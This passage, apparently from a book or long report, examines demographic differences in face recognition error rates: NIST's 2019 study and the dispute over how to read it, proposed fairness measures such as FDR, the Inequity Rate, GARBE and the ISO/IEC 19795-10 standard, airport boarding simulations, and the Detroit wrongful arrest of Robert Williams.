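NIST tested searches using only mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. It built three databases: one with 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, one with 500,000 black men and 500,000 black women, and one with 800,000 black men and 800,000 white men. If a person was in the database, NIST searched for them with a photo taken in a later calendar year, but no more than five years after the one in the database.

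The equal numbers matter because most false matches are between people of the same sex and race. If a database holds far more men than women, a man's photo is more likely to resemble someone in it, so men may get more false alarms even if the algorithm is no more likely to confuse two men than two women. NIST's balanced databases removed this effect. Police databases are not balanced, so an agency can't assume it will see the same differences as NIST did.

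Black men usually had slightly lower miss rates than white men. Women generally had higher miss rates than men, but with no threshold, many algorithms ranked the right person near the top more often for white women than for white men. This was less true of black women. Grother and colleagues suggest this was because other black women in the database scored high enough to push the right person down the list.

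When searches returned only matches that scored above a threshold, black women had the highest rate of false alarms, often about ten times the rate for white men. If an agency set the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for white men who weren't in the database produced a false alarm, a tenfold difference would mean about 3% for black women who weren't in it. In a system that looks for visa fraud or people under a deportation order, those alarms could lead to false accusations.

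Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false alarms between demographic groups for some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. NEC's was, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested. False alarm rates for these algorithms also stayed about the same as the database grew, which suggests that the developers were normalizing scores, as described earlier. During a search, the software can detect that a photo resembles an unusually large number of enrolled people and lower all of that photo's scores. Verification software compares only two photos, so it lacks this information.

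The finding shows that an algorithm can search accurately without a large difference in false alarms, but not that the same developers had solved the problem in verification. The balanced experiments also covered only black and white Americans in one age range, and "undetectable" means only that any remaining difference was too small for the test to detect.

Differences in false alarm rates don't matter directly when police search for leads without a threshold, but the higher scores that cause them could affect the person who reviews the list. If the screen displays similarity scores, a reviewer will see higher scores beside the wrong candidates in searches for black women, and may come to trust those scores. A study of fingerprint examiners found that the order of the candidates influenced them, but found little evidence that the scores did. Other research has found that people's ability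 to compare faces depends on both their own race and the race of the person in the photo. NIST did not test how scores, candidate order or race affect reviewers.

### Causes, cameras and acceptable differences

NIST didn't try to explain the differences it found. It had no measurements of skin tone, and estimating skin tone from the photos would have required another algorithm that might work better for some groups than others. NIST also didn't retrain any algorithm or ask developers to reduce the differences before the test.

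The study used no photos from the internet or from surveillance video. Critics had already complained that results from carefully taken portraits don't apply to everyday scenes. Grother and colleagues answer that many government systems do use good portraits, partly because agencies had worked to improve them, and that false matches differed between groups even in those photos. Both points are fair, but the study has no results for the frames from shop security cameras that a police force might search with.

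The study's most consequential omission was a limit on acceptable differences between groups. Grother and colleagues observe that no one had ever formally specified such a limit for any use of biometrics. They suggest that a standard might consider the consequences of each kind of error, which depend on the application.

Grother and colleagues explain the drawbacks of adjusting the threshold to fix a difference. In the earlier example, the owner of the door could raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70, which would lower group B's false match rate to the target of 0.0001. But the door would then reject 0.9% of legitimate users in both groups, up from 0.5%, and group A would get more protection than the owner had asked for. An owner might decide against raising the threshold if members of group B rarely appear. Grother and colleagues give the example of elderly people entering a nightclub.

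The owner could instead use a different threshold for each group, as the Florida researchers had suggested. A border gate might read the traveler's age, sex and nationality from the passport and look up the threshold for that group. Grother and colleagues reject the idea because criminals would learn which passports had the lower thresholds, and those passports would become more valuable to steal.

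Another option is to photograph the iris along with the face and require both to match. Iris patterns differ even between identical twins, and a 2019 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that false iris matches were no more common between people of the same sex, age and race than between other people. Cameras that capture both were already on sale, though photographing an iris from a distance is difficult and expensive.

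Developers had little incentive to make false match rates equal across groups. NIST had been giving them results by group since 2017 in the hope that they would act, but they entered the tests mainly to lower their overall false non-match rates. Grother and colleagues planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers to equalize false match rates.

### Two readings of the same results

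Within weeks, people on both sides were citing the study. In *The Critics Were Wrong*, McLaughlin and Castro (2020), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that the best algorithms are "neither racist nor sexist" and accused activists and several news outlets of misleading the public by calling facial recognition both.

They were right that averages over all the algorithms are misleading. The weakest algorithms in the study could match almost no one. An agency installs one algorithm, so only that algorithm's errors affect its citizens. Grother and colleagues refused to publish averages for a similar reason, and compared averaging the algorithms' results to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

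But McLaughlin and Castro also claimed that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups, and the study doesn't support this. NIST had found that *some* highly accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives. McLaughlin and Castro made their own list of the ten most accurate algorithms that had results by race and sex. Of the developers on that list, NIST had named only NEC as having an algorithm with no detectable difference in false positives. The list also included an NTechLab algorithm that Grother and colleagues had used to illustrate differences between groups. According to a note in McLaughlin and Castro's paper, six of the ten algorithms had more false positives for black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another.

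Their evidence on verification was also selective, though less obviously. They noted that 17 leading algorithms had low false non-match rates for black women and white men, but black people had the lowest false non-match rates in the mugshots. On false matches, they reported that for more than half of these algorithms, the rates for black men, Asian men and white women were no more than three times the rate for white men. They left black women, Asian women and American Indians, the groups with the largest differences, out of that comparison. They mentioned black and Asian women elsewhere, but only to say that several algorithms had low rates for one or the other at a stricter threshold.

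Parker made a similar case in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, written for the Security Industry Association, a trade group. He quoted NIST as finding that any demographic differences were "much smaller". In the original passage, Grother and colleagues were comparing false non-match rates with the errors of the sex classifiers in the MIT study. That comparison is correct and worth making, since even mediocre recognition algorithms failed far less often than 35% of the time. But it does not cover false matches, where NIST had found the largest differences. Parker acknowledged those differences later in the piece.

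Parker also noted that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshots. But NIST had set the thresholds to give white men a rate of 0.01%, so an algorithm could wrongly match another group up to 100 times as often without exceeding 1%.

Parker's doubts about the Somali results were better founded. One accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for Ethiopians, though the two countries are neighbors and, according to him, their populations are closely related. He suggested that something other than ethnicity, such as how the photos were taken, might explain the gap. NIST's checks make mislabeled identities an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a difference in the photography. Even without Somalia, the study found large differences for West Africans, East Asians and American Indians.

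Parker claimed that US police had never made a mistaken arrest with help from face recognition, but such arrests soon came to light.

The critics were right that most of the algorithms NIST tested made more mistakes for some groups than for others, and that women and people of African or Asian origin usually had more false matches. But the results don't fit the charge that face recognition in general is racist and sexist. Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in the mugshots, some Chinese algorithms didn't have a higher false match rate for East Asians, and a few search algorithms had no detectable difference in false alarms between groups.

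People reasonably feared that false matches would lead to false arrests, but the study could not determine whether they would. It tested algorithms on mugshots and official portraits. Whether police arrest the wrong person also depends on the quality of the photo they search with, who is in their database, and what an officer does with the list of candidates.

Much of the disagreement was about whether to compare ratios or absolute rates. McLaughlin and Castro gave the example of an algorithm from Camvi, whose false match rate was 13 times as high for American Indian women as for white men but still barely more than 1 in 10,000. Both rates are negligible for an office door that a few impostors try to get through each year. But if a bank faced a million fraudulent attempts to log in to other people's accounts, more than 100 would succeed at the higher rate and about 8 at the lower one, and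 most of the victims would be in one group.

McLaughlin and Castro complained that many critics refused to say how much accuracy would be enough, and took this as a sign that the critics really objected to the technology for other reasons. But they proposed no limit on the difference between groups. They said only that the government should set accuracy standards for the systems it uses, and that demanding identical performance for every group would be impractical.

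## The search for one number to express group differences

Setting a limit on differences between groups requires a number to apply it to, but NIST's 2019 study had supplied far too many. *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022) shows the false match rates of a single Dahua algorithm as a grid. Each side lists 220 groups defined by country, age and sex, so the grid has 48,400 cells. That is too much detail for a buyer comparing 50 algorithms or a regulator writing a rule.

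Shorter tables are also hard to compare. Grother also gives results for a Canon algorithm that searched a database of 1.6 million. At a threshold that produced false alarms in 1 of every 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45, the rate was about 9 in 1,000 for women of the same age and about 30 in 1,000 for girls aged 12 to 15. A rival algorithm might do better for women and worse for girls, and the buyer would then need some way to decide which algorithm's error rates were more even.

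Regulators had a similar need. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, observe that governments in the EU, the US, Australia and the UK had adopted or proposed rules banning discrimination by such systems or requiring tests for it. No standard yet explained how to measure such discrimination. Grother also wanted a summary figure to serve "as a target for designers to optimize".

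The proposals are easiest to compare on one invented algorithm, tested on four groups at a single threshold:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 impostor comparisons | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| False non-match rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

### Idiap's difference and NIST's ratio

In *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020), de Freitas Pereira and Marcel of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which they called the first measure for comparing the fairness of biometric verification systems. They agreed with NIST that a tester should use one threshold for everyone. Their complaint was that NIST discussed the two error rates separately, and at only one threshold. In their definition, a system is fair if every group has the same FMR and the same FNMR at a given threshold T, within some tolerance.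 The FDR takes the largest gap between any two groups in each error rate and combines the two gaps:

$$\text{FDR}(T)=1-\left[\alpha\,\max_{i,j}|\text{FMR}_i-\text{FMR}_j|+(1-\alpha)\,\max_{i,j}|\text{FNMR}_i-\text{FNMR}_j|\right]$$

The user chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much false matches matter. A score of 1 means no difference between groups.

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel tried the measure on two synthetic systems with three groups each. The fair system scored at least 0.992 at every threshold they reported, while the unfair one scored 0.75 at a strict threshold, where it failed to match 11% of genuine pairs in one group and 61% in another. But almost all of the unfairness they built in was in false non-matches. The groups' false match rates never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points, so the trial revealed little about how the measure handles false matches.

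The FDR can hide large relative differences in false match rates. In the four-group example, the largest gap between groups is 0.00031 for false matches and 0.005 for false non-matches. With equal weights, the FDR is 0.997, which looks almost perfectly fair, although people in group 4 are 32 times as likely to be falsely matched as people in group 1. Cutting group 4's false match rate from 32 to 4 per 100,000 would raise the FDR by 0.00014, while cutting its false non-match rate from 1.5% to 1.4% would raise it by 0.0005. A developer who treated the FDR as a target would therefore work on false non-matches and leave false matches alone.

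NIST offered an alternative in March 2021. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*, Grother told a European biometrics meeting that Idiap's work advanced the field, and introduced a measure based on ratios. NIST's Inequity Rate (IR) divides the worst group's rate by the best group's:

$$\text{IR}(T)=\left(\frac{\max_i \text{FMR}_i}{\min_i \text{FMR}_i}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\max_i \text{FNMR}_i}{\min_i \text{FNMR}_i}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

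Here 1 means equality and larger numbers are worse. In the example, the two ratios are 32 and 1.5, and with equal weights the Inequity Rate is the square root of 32 × 1.5, or 6.9. Ratios make the two kinds of error roughly comparable even though one is hundreds of times rarer.

But an algorithm with an FMR ratio of 4 and an FNMR ratio of 12 would also score 6.9. It would mostly inconvenience legitimate users in its worst group, whereas the algorithm in the example mostly exposes people to false matches. That difference should matter a great deal to a border agency or a police force choosing between them. The Inequity Rate also divides by the lowest error rates in the test, which are based on the fewest errors. Grother acknowledged at the meeting that NIST needed more data before the measure would work well for false non-matches.

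### 2,016 error rates copied by hand

Neither proposal had been tested on a large set of real results. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) set out to test them in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. Most of them worked at the Maryland Test Facility, which tests biometric systems for the Department of Homeland Security. They needed both error rates for each demographic group, at one threshold per algorithm, for many algorithms. Such data is hard to get because few users or developers have access to more than a handful of algorithms, and large sets of photos with reliable demographic labels are scarce.

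NIST had already published the error rates that Howard and colleagues needed, but only as charts in a PDF. An annex to the 2019 study gave eight false match rates and eight false non-match rates for each of 126 algorithms, one of each for every combination of race and sex in the mugshots. Howard and colleagues typed all 2,016 numbers into a machine-readable file and put it online for other researchers.

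This is a good example of scientists building on a test that NIST ran for agencies and policymakers. NIST had published error rates so that readers could judge algorithms, and Howard and colleagues used those rates to judge ways of measuring fairness. They were not complete outsiders, because Homeland Security paid for their work and had also supplied photos for NIST's study.

More than 95% of the algorithms had an FDR between 0.9 and 1, so most of the scale went unused. α typically had to be at least 0.99 for the false match gap to contribute as much as the false non-match gap. A user who set α to 0.9 to make false matches the main concern would usually have got a score that still depended mostly on false non-matches.

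The Inequity Rate did better. It ranged from 2.4 to 26.4 with equal weights, and false matches meaningfully affected it. But it has no upper limit, and reached 63.1 in the study, so a buyer has no fixed reference for judging whether a score of 7 is good. It also can't be calculated if any group has no errors.

Howard and colleagues then proposed their own measure, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists have used for a century to describe inequality of income. For n groups with error rates x and an average rate x̄,

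$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}\qquad \text{GARBE}=\alpha\,G_{\text{FMR}}+(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{FNMR}}$$

G is 0 when every group has the same rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for small numbers of groups. Without it, G could not exceed 0.75 with four groups.

In the example, the six gaps between pairs of false match rates are 1, 2, 3, 28, 30 and 31, which add up to 95. The formula counts each pair twice, so the total is 190. The average rate is 9.75, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 9.75 = 312, and 190/312 is 0.61. The correction raises this to 0.81. The same calculation for false non-matches gives 0.12, so GARBE with equal weights is 0.47. The real algorithms scored between 0.17 and 0.62.

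GARBE met all three criteria that Howard and colleagues had set for a useful measure. Both kinds of error should affect the measure in an intuitive way, it should have recognizable reference points, and a tester should be able to calculate it when a group has no errors. This result counts less in GARBE's favor because they wrote the criteria in response to problems they had found in the other two measures.

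A scale that stops at 1 also has a drawback, because a score already near 1 has little room to rise. If group 4's false match rate rose tenfold, to 320 per 100,000, the Gini coefficient for false matches would rise only from 0.81 to 0.98. Howard and colleagues warn that a tester can lower the score by merging groups. If a tester combined groups 1 and 4 in the example and reported their average rate, 16.5 per 100,000, the coefficient would fall from 0.81 to 0.64, and the ratio of worst to best from 32 to about 8, without any change to the algorithm. Howard and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting the measure also state how they formed the groups and how large each was.

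A measure of equality is not enough by itself to choose an algorithm. Software that rejects every pair of photos would be useless, but it would get a perfect FDR of 1 because every group would have an FNMR of 100% and an FMR of zero. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted GARBE against each algorithm's overall FNMR and discarded any algorithm that did worse than another on both measures. Nine of the 126 were left. The most accurate was DiDi's, with an FNMR of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54. One from Intellifusion had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37.

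A buyer who chose Intellifusion's algorithm over DiDi's would turn away about 160 more legitimate users in every 100,000. The buyer can judge how much that matters, but the benefit, a drop of 0.17 in GARBE, is harder to judge because the formula gives no way to convert it into a number of people spared a false match.

### The worst group over the geometric mean

In July 2022 NIST published a draft of NIST IR 8429, its own review of the options. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST took up the Maryland team's three criteria, added two more, and found that no measure was perfectly suited to the job. Its leading candidate compares the worst group's rate with the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

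$$\frac{\max_i x_i}{\left(x_1 x_2\cdots x_n\right)^{1/n}}$$

In the example, 1 × 2 × 4 × 32 is 256, so the geometric mean is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Group 4's false match rate is 8 times the geometric mean.

The more familiar arithmetic mean works poorly here because the worst group inflates it. In the example, the arithmetic mean is 9.75, mostly because of group 4, so group 4's rate is only 3.3 times the mean. With four groups, that ratio cannot exceed 4, however high the worst group's rate is. If group 4's rate rose tenfold, its ratio to the arithmetic mean would rise from 3.3 to 3.9, while its ratio to the geometric mean would rise from 8 to 45.

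The geometric mean is also less sensitive than the Inequity Rate to the best group's result, which is why *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions* (Solano, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the more robust choice. If group 1's false match rate fell a hundredfold, to 0.01 per 100,000, the ratio of worst to best would rise from 32 to 3,200, but the ratio of worst to geometric mean would rise only from 8 to 25.

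Both scores would get worse even though the only change was that group 1 became safer. According to Biometric Update, NIST's draft discusses how to avoid implying that an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another is worse than one that makes more errors for both.

The extreme case is a group with no errors at all. Here is what happens to each measure if the test finds no false matches in group 1:

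| Measure (equal weights where it combines both errors) | Value if all groups are equal | Original example | No false matches in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 1 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Inequity Rate | 1 | 6.9 | Undefined |
| Worst over best FMR | 1 | 32 | Undefined |
| Worst over arithmetic mean FMR | 1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Worst over geometric mean FMR | 1 | 8 | Undefined |
| Corrected Gini coefficient for FMR | 0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
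| GARBE | 0 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The geometric mean fails when one group's rate is zero, because the product is then zero. One remedy is to replace the zero with a small number. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, use 1.5 divided by the size of the group, which is half the upper limit that the rule of three gives.

The result then depends on the value substituted for zero. If NIST had made 100,000 impostor comparisons in group 1 and found no false matches, the substitute rate would be 1.5 per 100,000 and the worst group's rate would be 7.2 times the geometric mean. If it had made a million and still found none, the substitute would be 0.15 per 100,000 and the ratio would rise to 12.9, so the larger test would make the algorithm look less fair. In November 2022, Vemury and Howard still listed the treatment of zero error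 rates as an open question for the international standard.

NIST applied its measure to each kind of error separately, and the first results followed the pattern of the 2019 study. Almost every algorithm scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, while scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. Verihubs, a vendor, quotes an example from the draft of the group differences that can produce such scores. At the threshold where Polish men aged 35 to 50 falsely matched once in 25,000 comparisons, Nigerian women aged 65 or older did so about once in 35.

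### Differences that arise by chance

Schuckers and colleagues object to all of these formulas for a different reason. Groups will have different error rates in any finite test, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for all of them, and a summary figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance. Idiap's definition of fairness has a tolerance, but the user picks it instead of deriving it from the data. Schuckers and colleagues acknowledge that NIST does include estimates of uncertainty in its reports.

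The proposed remedy is the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the people in the test, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The tester recalculates each group's FNMR, notes the largest change from the original figures, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of those changes gives a margin around the overall rate. If a group's rate falls outside that margin, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

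They tested the method on simulated people whose true FNMR was 2.5% in every group. Each person made ten attempts, and failures by the same person tended to cluster. With 1,200 people divided into six groups, the margin for a ratio was a factor of about 2.5 at the 95th percentile. With 400 people it was a factor of 290, so no ratio that a real test was likely to produce would have been evidence of unfairness. The margin for a difference grew much less, from 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Ratios quickly become useless when errors are few, even though they are the natural way to compare false match rates.

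Schuckers and colleagues also ran an open-source algorithm on mugshots of 13,160 people. The FNMR was 5.3% for white people and 2.4% for black people, and 5.7% for women and 2.5% for men. Chance could account for rates between about 2.3% and 3.6%, so it does not explain the higher rates for white people and for women in that dataset. The threshold allowed a false match rate of 10%, which is far too high for a working system, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a finding about face recognition.

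NIST has far more photos than this, but a larger test only reduces the tendency of measures based on the worst group to overstate the true difference. The highest of many measured rates is probably high partly by chance, and the overstatement tends to grow as the tester defines more groups.

Solano and colleagues, some of whom work for the biometrics company Veridas, add that the few errors at a strict threshold may come from poor photos. A fairness score based on those errors could then make an algorithm look biased when the problem was the photos. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) proposes measures that avoid this by comparing all the similarity scores instead of counting errors, so they need no threshold.

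But when Solano and colleagues tried one such measure on highly accurate systems, it didn't consistently detect the differences in error. Errors come from the extreme ends of the score distributions, and the far more numerous ordinary scores dominated the measure. Their own measure splits each distribution and, in the version they recommend, gives 80% of the weight to the most extreme 5% of scores. That makes it close to a count of errors, and a border agency would still need the error rates to know how many travelers it will stop.

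### The international standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project on the subject in August 2020, eight months after NIST's study came out. The project produced ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). National delegations and experts sent 309 comments on the first four drafts.

The standard covers two measures for comparing more than two groups: the worst error rate divided by the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. NIST describes both as mandated. The tester calculates each measure separately for false matches and false non-matches, which produces at least four numbers. By November 2022 the drafters had demoted measures that combine the two kinds of error, and the published version includes them only in a non-binding annex. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) is therefore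 also correct that the standard prescribes no single fairness figure.

I think this was the right outcome. Any combined figure needs a weight α, and choosing it means deciding how many travelers wrongly stopped at a gate are as bad as one person wrongly matched. The answer depends on how the algorithm will be used, and a buyer who sees only the combined score can't apply a different weight.

The standard also addresses differences that could arise by chance. Before a test begins, the tester must write down which groups to compare, how large a difference the test should be able to detect, and how many people that requires. The standard has sections on calculating uncertainty and sample size, which the original formulas did not cover.

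Its rules on labels are stricter than NIST's early practice. Testers should not infer someone's group from the photo the algorithm will compare, because a distorted photo could then affect both the label and the score. They must determine a person's sex by asking them or analyzing DNA. NIST's 2002 test, in which a staff member sorted tens of thousands of visa photos into men and women by eye, would not comply.

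The standard leaves regulators and purchasers to decide what level of difference between groups is acceptable, but specifies which calculations to base that limit on.

These measures are also used beyond the products that NIST tests for buyers. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* uses such measures to study general-purpose language models that can compare two photos of faces.

### NIST's current tables

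The table on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now lists several measures for each verification algorithm, which NIST still calls drafts. For false matches, NIST divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. It compares images of different people within the same group, and sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003.

The table lists the best and worst groups' FMRs, the ratio between them, the worst rate divided by each kind of mean, and the Gini coefficient. Another column shows how far a typical group is from the geometric mean, calculated by dividing each group's rate by that mean, taking the base-10 logarithm, and averaging the absolute values. In the four-group example the average is 0.45, so a typical group's rate differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 2.8.

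The remaining columns are ratios that compare East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35. They are easier to interpret because they show which group is worse off, which a Gini coefficient can't do. NIST reports false non-matches in a separate table, by region of birth only. It gives no combined score because the relative importance of the two kinds of error depends on the application.

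NIST's tables for searches cover eight groups, men and women from each of four regions. A guide that NIST updated in December 2025 shows how widely the results vary. In one case, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms as Eastern European women, and in another, West African women had about 19 times as many. With a different algorithm, no group had more than 3 times as many.

NIST warns that these figures depend partly on who is in the database. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of women enrolled from the same region, then with equal numbers enrolled the factor of 200 would fall to about 60 and the factor of 19 would rise to about 50. On that assumption, the makeup of the database explains most of the tenfold gap between East Asian and West African women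 in the raw figures.

Large differences remain. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that the leading developers on NIST's verification benchmarks had changed but differences between demographic groups persisted.

### Whether developers changed course

In March 2021, before NIST had published any summary scores, Grother said that several developers had begun to work on group differences but many had not. At the time, a leading NTechLab algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000 for Europeans, 1 in 1,000 for Nigerians and 1 in 500 for Koreans.

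The measures were soon used in advertising. When NIST published its draft in July 2022, the vendor Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across the black and white test groups. The algorithm's false match rate for its worst group was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both statements can be true because NIST's measure also covers people from other regions. A customer who read only the announcement would have missed the larger difference.

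Two months later, Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported that Idemia had declared its algorithm the fairest of the 100 most accurate. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security still listed "Top Tier in Fairness" for false alarms in searches next to its accuracy rankings. Companies evidently believe customers look at these columns.

It is harder to establish whether the measures changed the algorithms. Biometric Update reported in July 2022 that group differences had decreased as developers concentrated on them. But that improvement came before the summary scores, so it must have come from the 2019 study, the political argument around it or larger training sets. At the March 2021 meeting, an Idemia researcher was already describing how to reduce bias by balancing the training photos and changing the loss function, the quantity a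 network learns to minimize.

The summary scores may have kept pressure on developers since then, at least on companies that compete for government customers. Differences between groups persisted in 2026, which suggests that many other developers still put overall accuracy first. NIST's own table encourages this to some extent, since NIST put the false non-match rate in the first column of results so that readers can look at the more accurate algorithms first.

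## From test scores to police and border use

NIST measures how well software performs on stored photos. When an airport or a police force uses the software, errors that don't appear in NIST's tables can come from the cameras, the lighting, people in a hurry and the staff who decide what to do with each result.

### Stored photos, volunteers and real users

The FRVT 2000 report recommended testing in three stages, and international standards now cover all three. One stage is the technology evaluation, which NIST runs on stored photos. The tester can make billions of comparisons, which helps measure rare false matches, and can repeat them exactly with newer algorithms. But no one is photographed during the test, so it can't measure how often a camera fails to take a usable picture.

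In a scenario evaluation, volunteers walk through a copy of the real setting. The tester knows who everyone is and can see whether an error came from the camera or the software. But a few hundred volunteers are too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million, and they may be more patient than travelers in a hurry.

In an operational evaluation, testers observe the installed system with its real users, so they can measure actual delays and refusals. But they often can't be sure who each person is, and an impostor who gets through looks like any other successful user. Being measured can also change how people behave.

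Scenario tests have shown that accuracy depends heavily on the camera. In Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool*, a Homeland Security official says that systems in the department's 2022 trials correctly matched 95% of people. Problems with taking the photo caused 75% of the errors, so a perfect matching algorithm would have prevented only about a quarter of them.

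Sirotin (2021), of the Maryland Test Facility, describes an experiment with one matching system and 11 camera systems. Two photos of the same person scored higher when the person's face was lighter, and lightness predicted the score better than race did. The size of the effect depended on the camera system. An agency could therefore buy an algorithm that showed small differences between groups on NIST's photos and get larger differences with its own cameras.

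Results from actual use are scarcer and usually come from the operator. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*, Homeland Security found its fully operational systems worked more than 99% of the time on average. That figure doesn't show how often the systems accepted the wrong person.

### Boarding a plane by face

In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which a camera at the departure gate photographs each passenger and software looks for a match among the people booked on the flight. A match replaces the boarding pass and, for visa holders, also serves as a record that they have left the country.

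Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, NIST IR 8381, estimated how many passengers such a system would fail to recognize. They built databases for 567 simulated flights of 420 people each, using photos taken when travelers entered the country, and searched them with photos taken at departure. In a second experiment, they enlarged each database to 42,000 people to represent an airport-wide security checkpoint. They set the threshold so that about 1 in 3,333 searches for people who weren't in the database would return a match.

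These are the shares of travelers that four of the algorithms failed to match:

| Algorithm | Flight, one stored photo each | Flight, several stored photos each | Checkpoint, one stored photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10 (February 2021) | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.61% |
| CloudWalk-HR-0 (February 2021) | 0.18% | 0.03% | 0.43% |
| NEC-3 (October 2018) | 1.29% | 0.99% | 1.78% |
| Idemia-4 (June 2018) | 8.13% | 4.96% | 17.81% |

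With one stored photo per passenger, VisionLabs' algorithm would fail to recognize about one passenger every two flights, NEC's about five per flight and Idemia's about 34 per flight. VisionLabs' algorithm boarded everyone on 428 of the 567 flights, and on 545 when it had an average of six photos per passenger. At a checkpoint with 42,000 travelers a day, CloudWalk's algorithm would stop about 180 people and NEC's about 750.

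NEC-3 had been among the best algorithms on mugshots, but on these lower-quality photos a Microsoft algorithm from the same month did better, missing only 0.71% of passengers. With 42,000 people in the database, NEC-3 again did better than Microsoft's algorithm. An airline therefore needs test results for its own kind of photo and size of database.

A passenger the system misses can try again or show a passport to airline staff, so most misses only cause a delay. But if staff check the passport instead, the government's only record of the departure is the airline's passenger list, and it may later investigate whether the traveler overstayed a visa. The manual check also offers a way around the system. A visa holder who wants to stay could send an accomplice to board in their place, and if the camera rejected the accomplice, gate staff might still let the accomplice board after a quick look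 at the documents.

Grother and colleagues calculate that the threshold would allow one mismatch in about eight flights, since 3,333 divided by 420 is about eight. The calculation treats every passenger as someone who isn't on the flight. But nearly everyone at a gate is on the flight, and their own photo will usually outscore a stranger's, so mismatches should be rarer.

US legislation from 2007 calls for the government to verify 97% of travelers' departures, which allows about 13 misses on a flight of 420. Almost all the algorithms met that level in the simulation. Grother and colleagues still do not conclude that the real system complies with the law, given the problems seen on a visit to five airports in June 2019. Some cameras didn't trigger until the traveler stepped away and came back. Staff sent some travelers to the manual check, sometimes because they looked too tall or too short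 for the camera, and children stood on tiptoe to be seen. Sometimes the camera photographed gate staff by accident and the software matched them to passengers.

Other differences make the estimates too pessimistic. NIST had no passport photos, which are better than the arrival photos it used, and it filled each flight with people from one region of the world, which makes false matches more likely. It also had no record of which camera took which picture, so an airline can't use the study to choose a camera.

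### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Most people at a boarding gate want the camera to recognize them, but in a police search, the person in the photo usually didn't pose for it and may not be in the database.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for about 30 hours. He was not at the shop during the theft. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a face recognition search.

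The investigation began with a poor-quality still from the shop's security video, which showed a man in a baseball cap in bad light. The Michigan State Police used it to search a database, and the candidates included an old driver's license photo of Williams. Such a search always returns candidates, so someone has to reject the wrong ones, and the examiner did not reject Williams.

Detroit police then put his photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and police treated this as confirmation, although she was comparing the same image with the same face that the software had already found similar. They arrested him without establishing where he had been at the time of the theft.

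The algorithm ranked an innocent man as a likely match, and a better algorithm might not have. But if the thief wasn't in the database, no algorithm could have returned the right person. A more accurate algorithm could even make the lineup a less reliable check, because its wrong candidates may look more like the thief. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a lineup that directly follows one.

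NIST has studied human reviewers separately from algorithms. Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST’s facial recognition research*, reports that trained forensic examiners can often identify someone after seeing only one or two features and prefer to start with the ears. This evidence is about trained specialists, not reviewers such as a shop's security contractor.

### The tests of UK police software

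Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's counterpart to NIST, has tested the software that police use. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) studied three uses of NEC's NeoFace for London's Metropolitan Police. In live recognition, cameras scan passersby for people on a watchlist. In retrospective searches, police try to identify someone from a photo of an earlier incident. In the third use, an officer photographs a person with a phone to check who they are.

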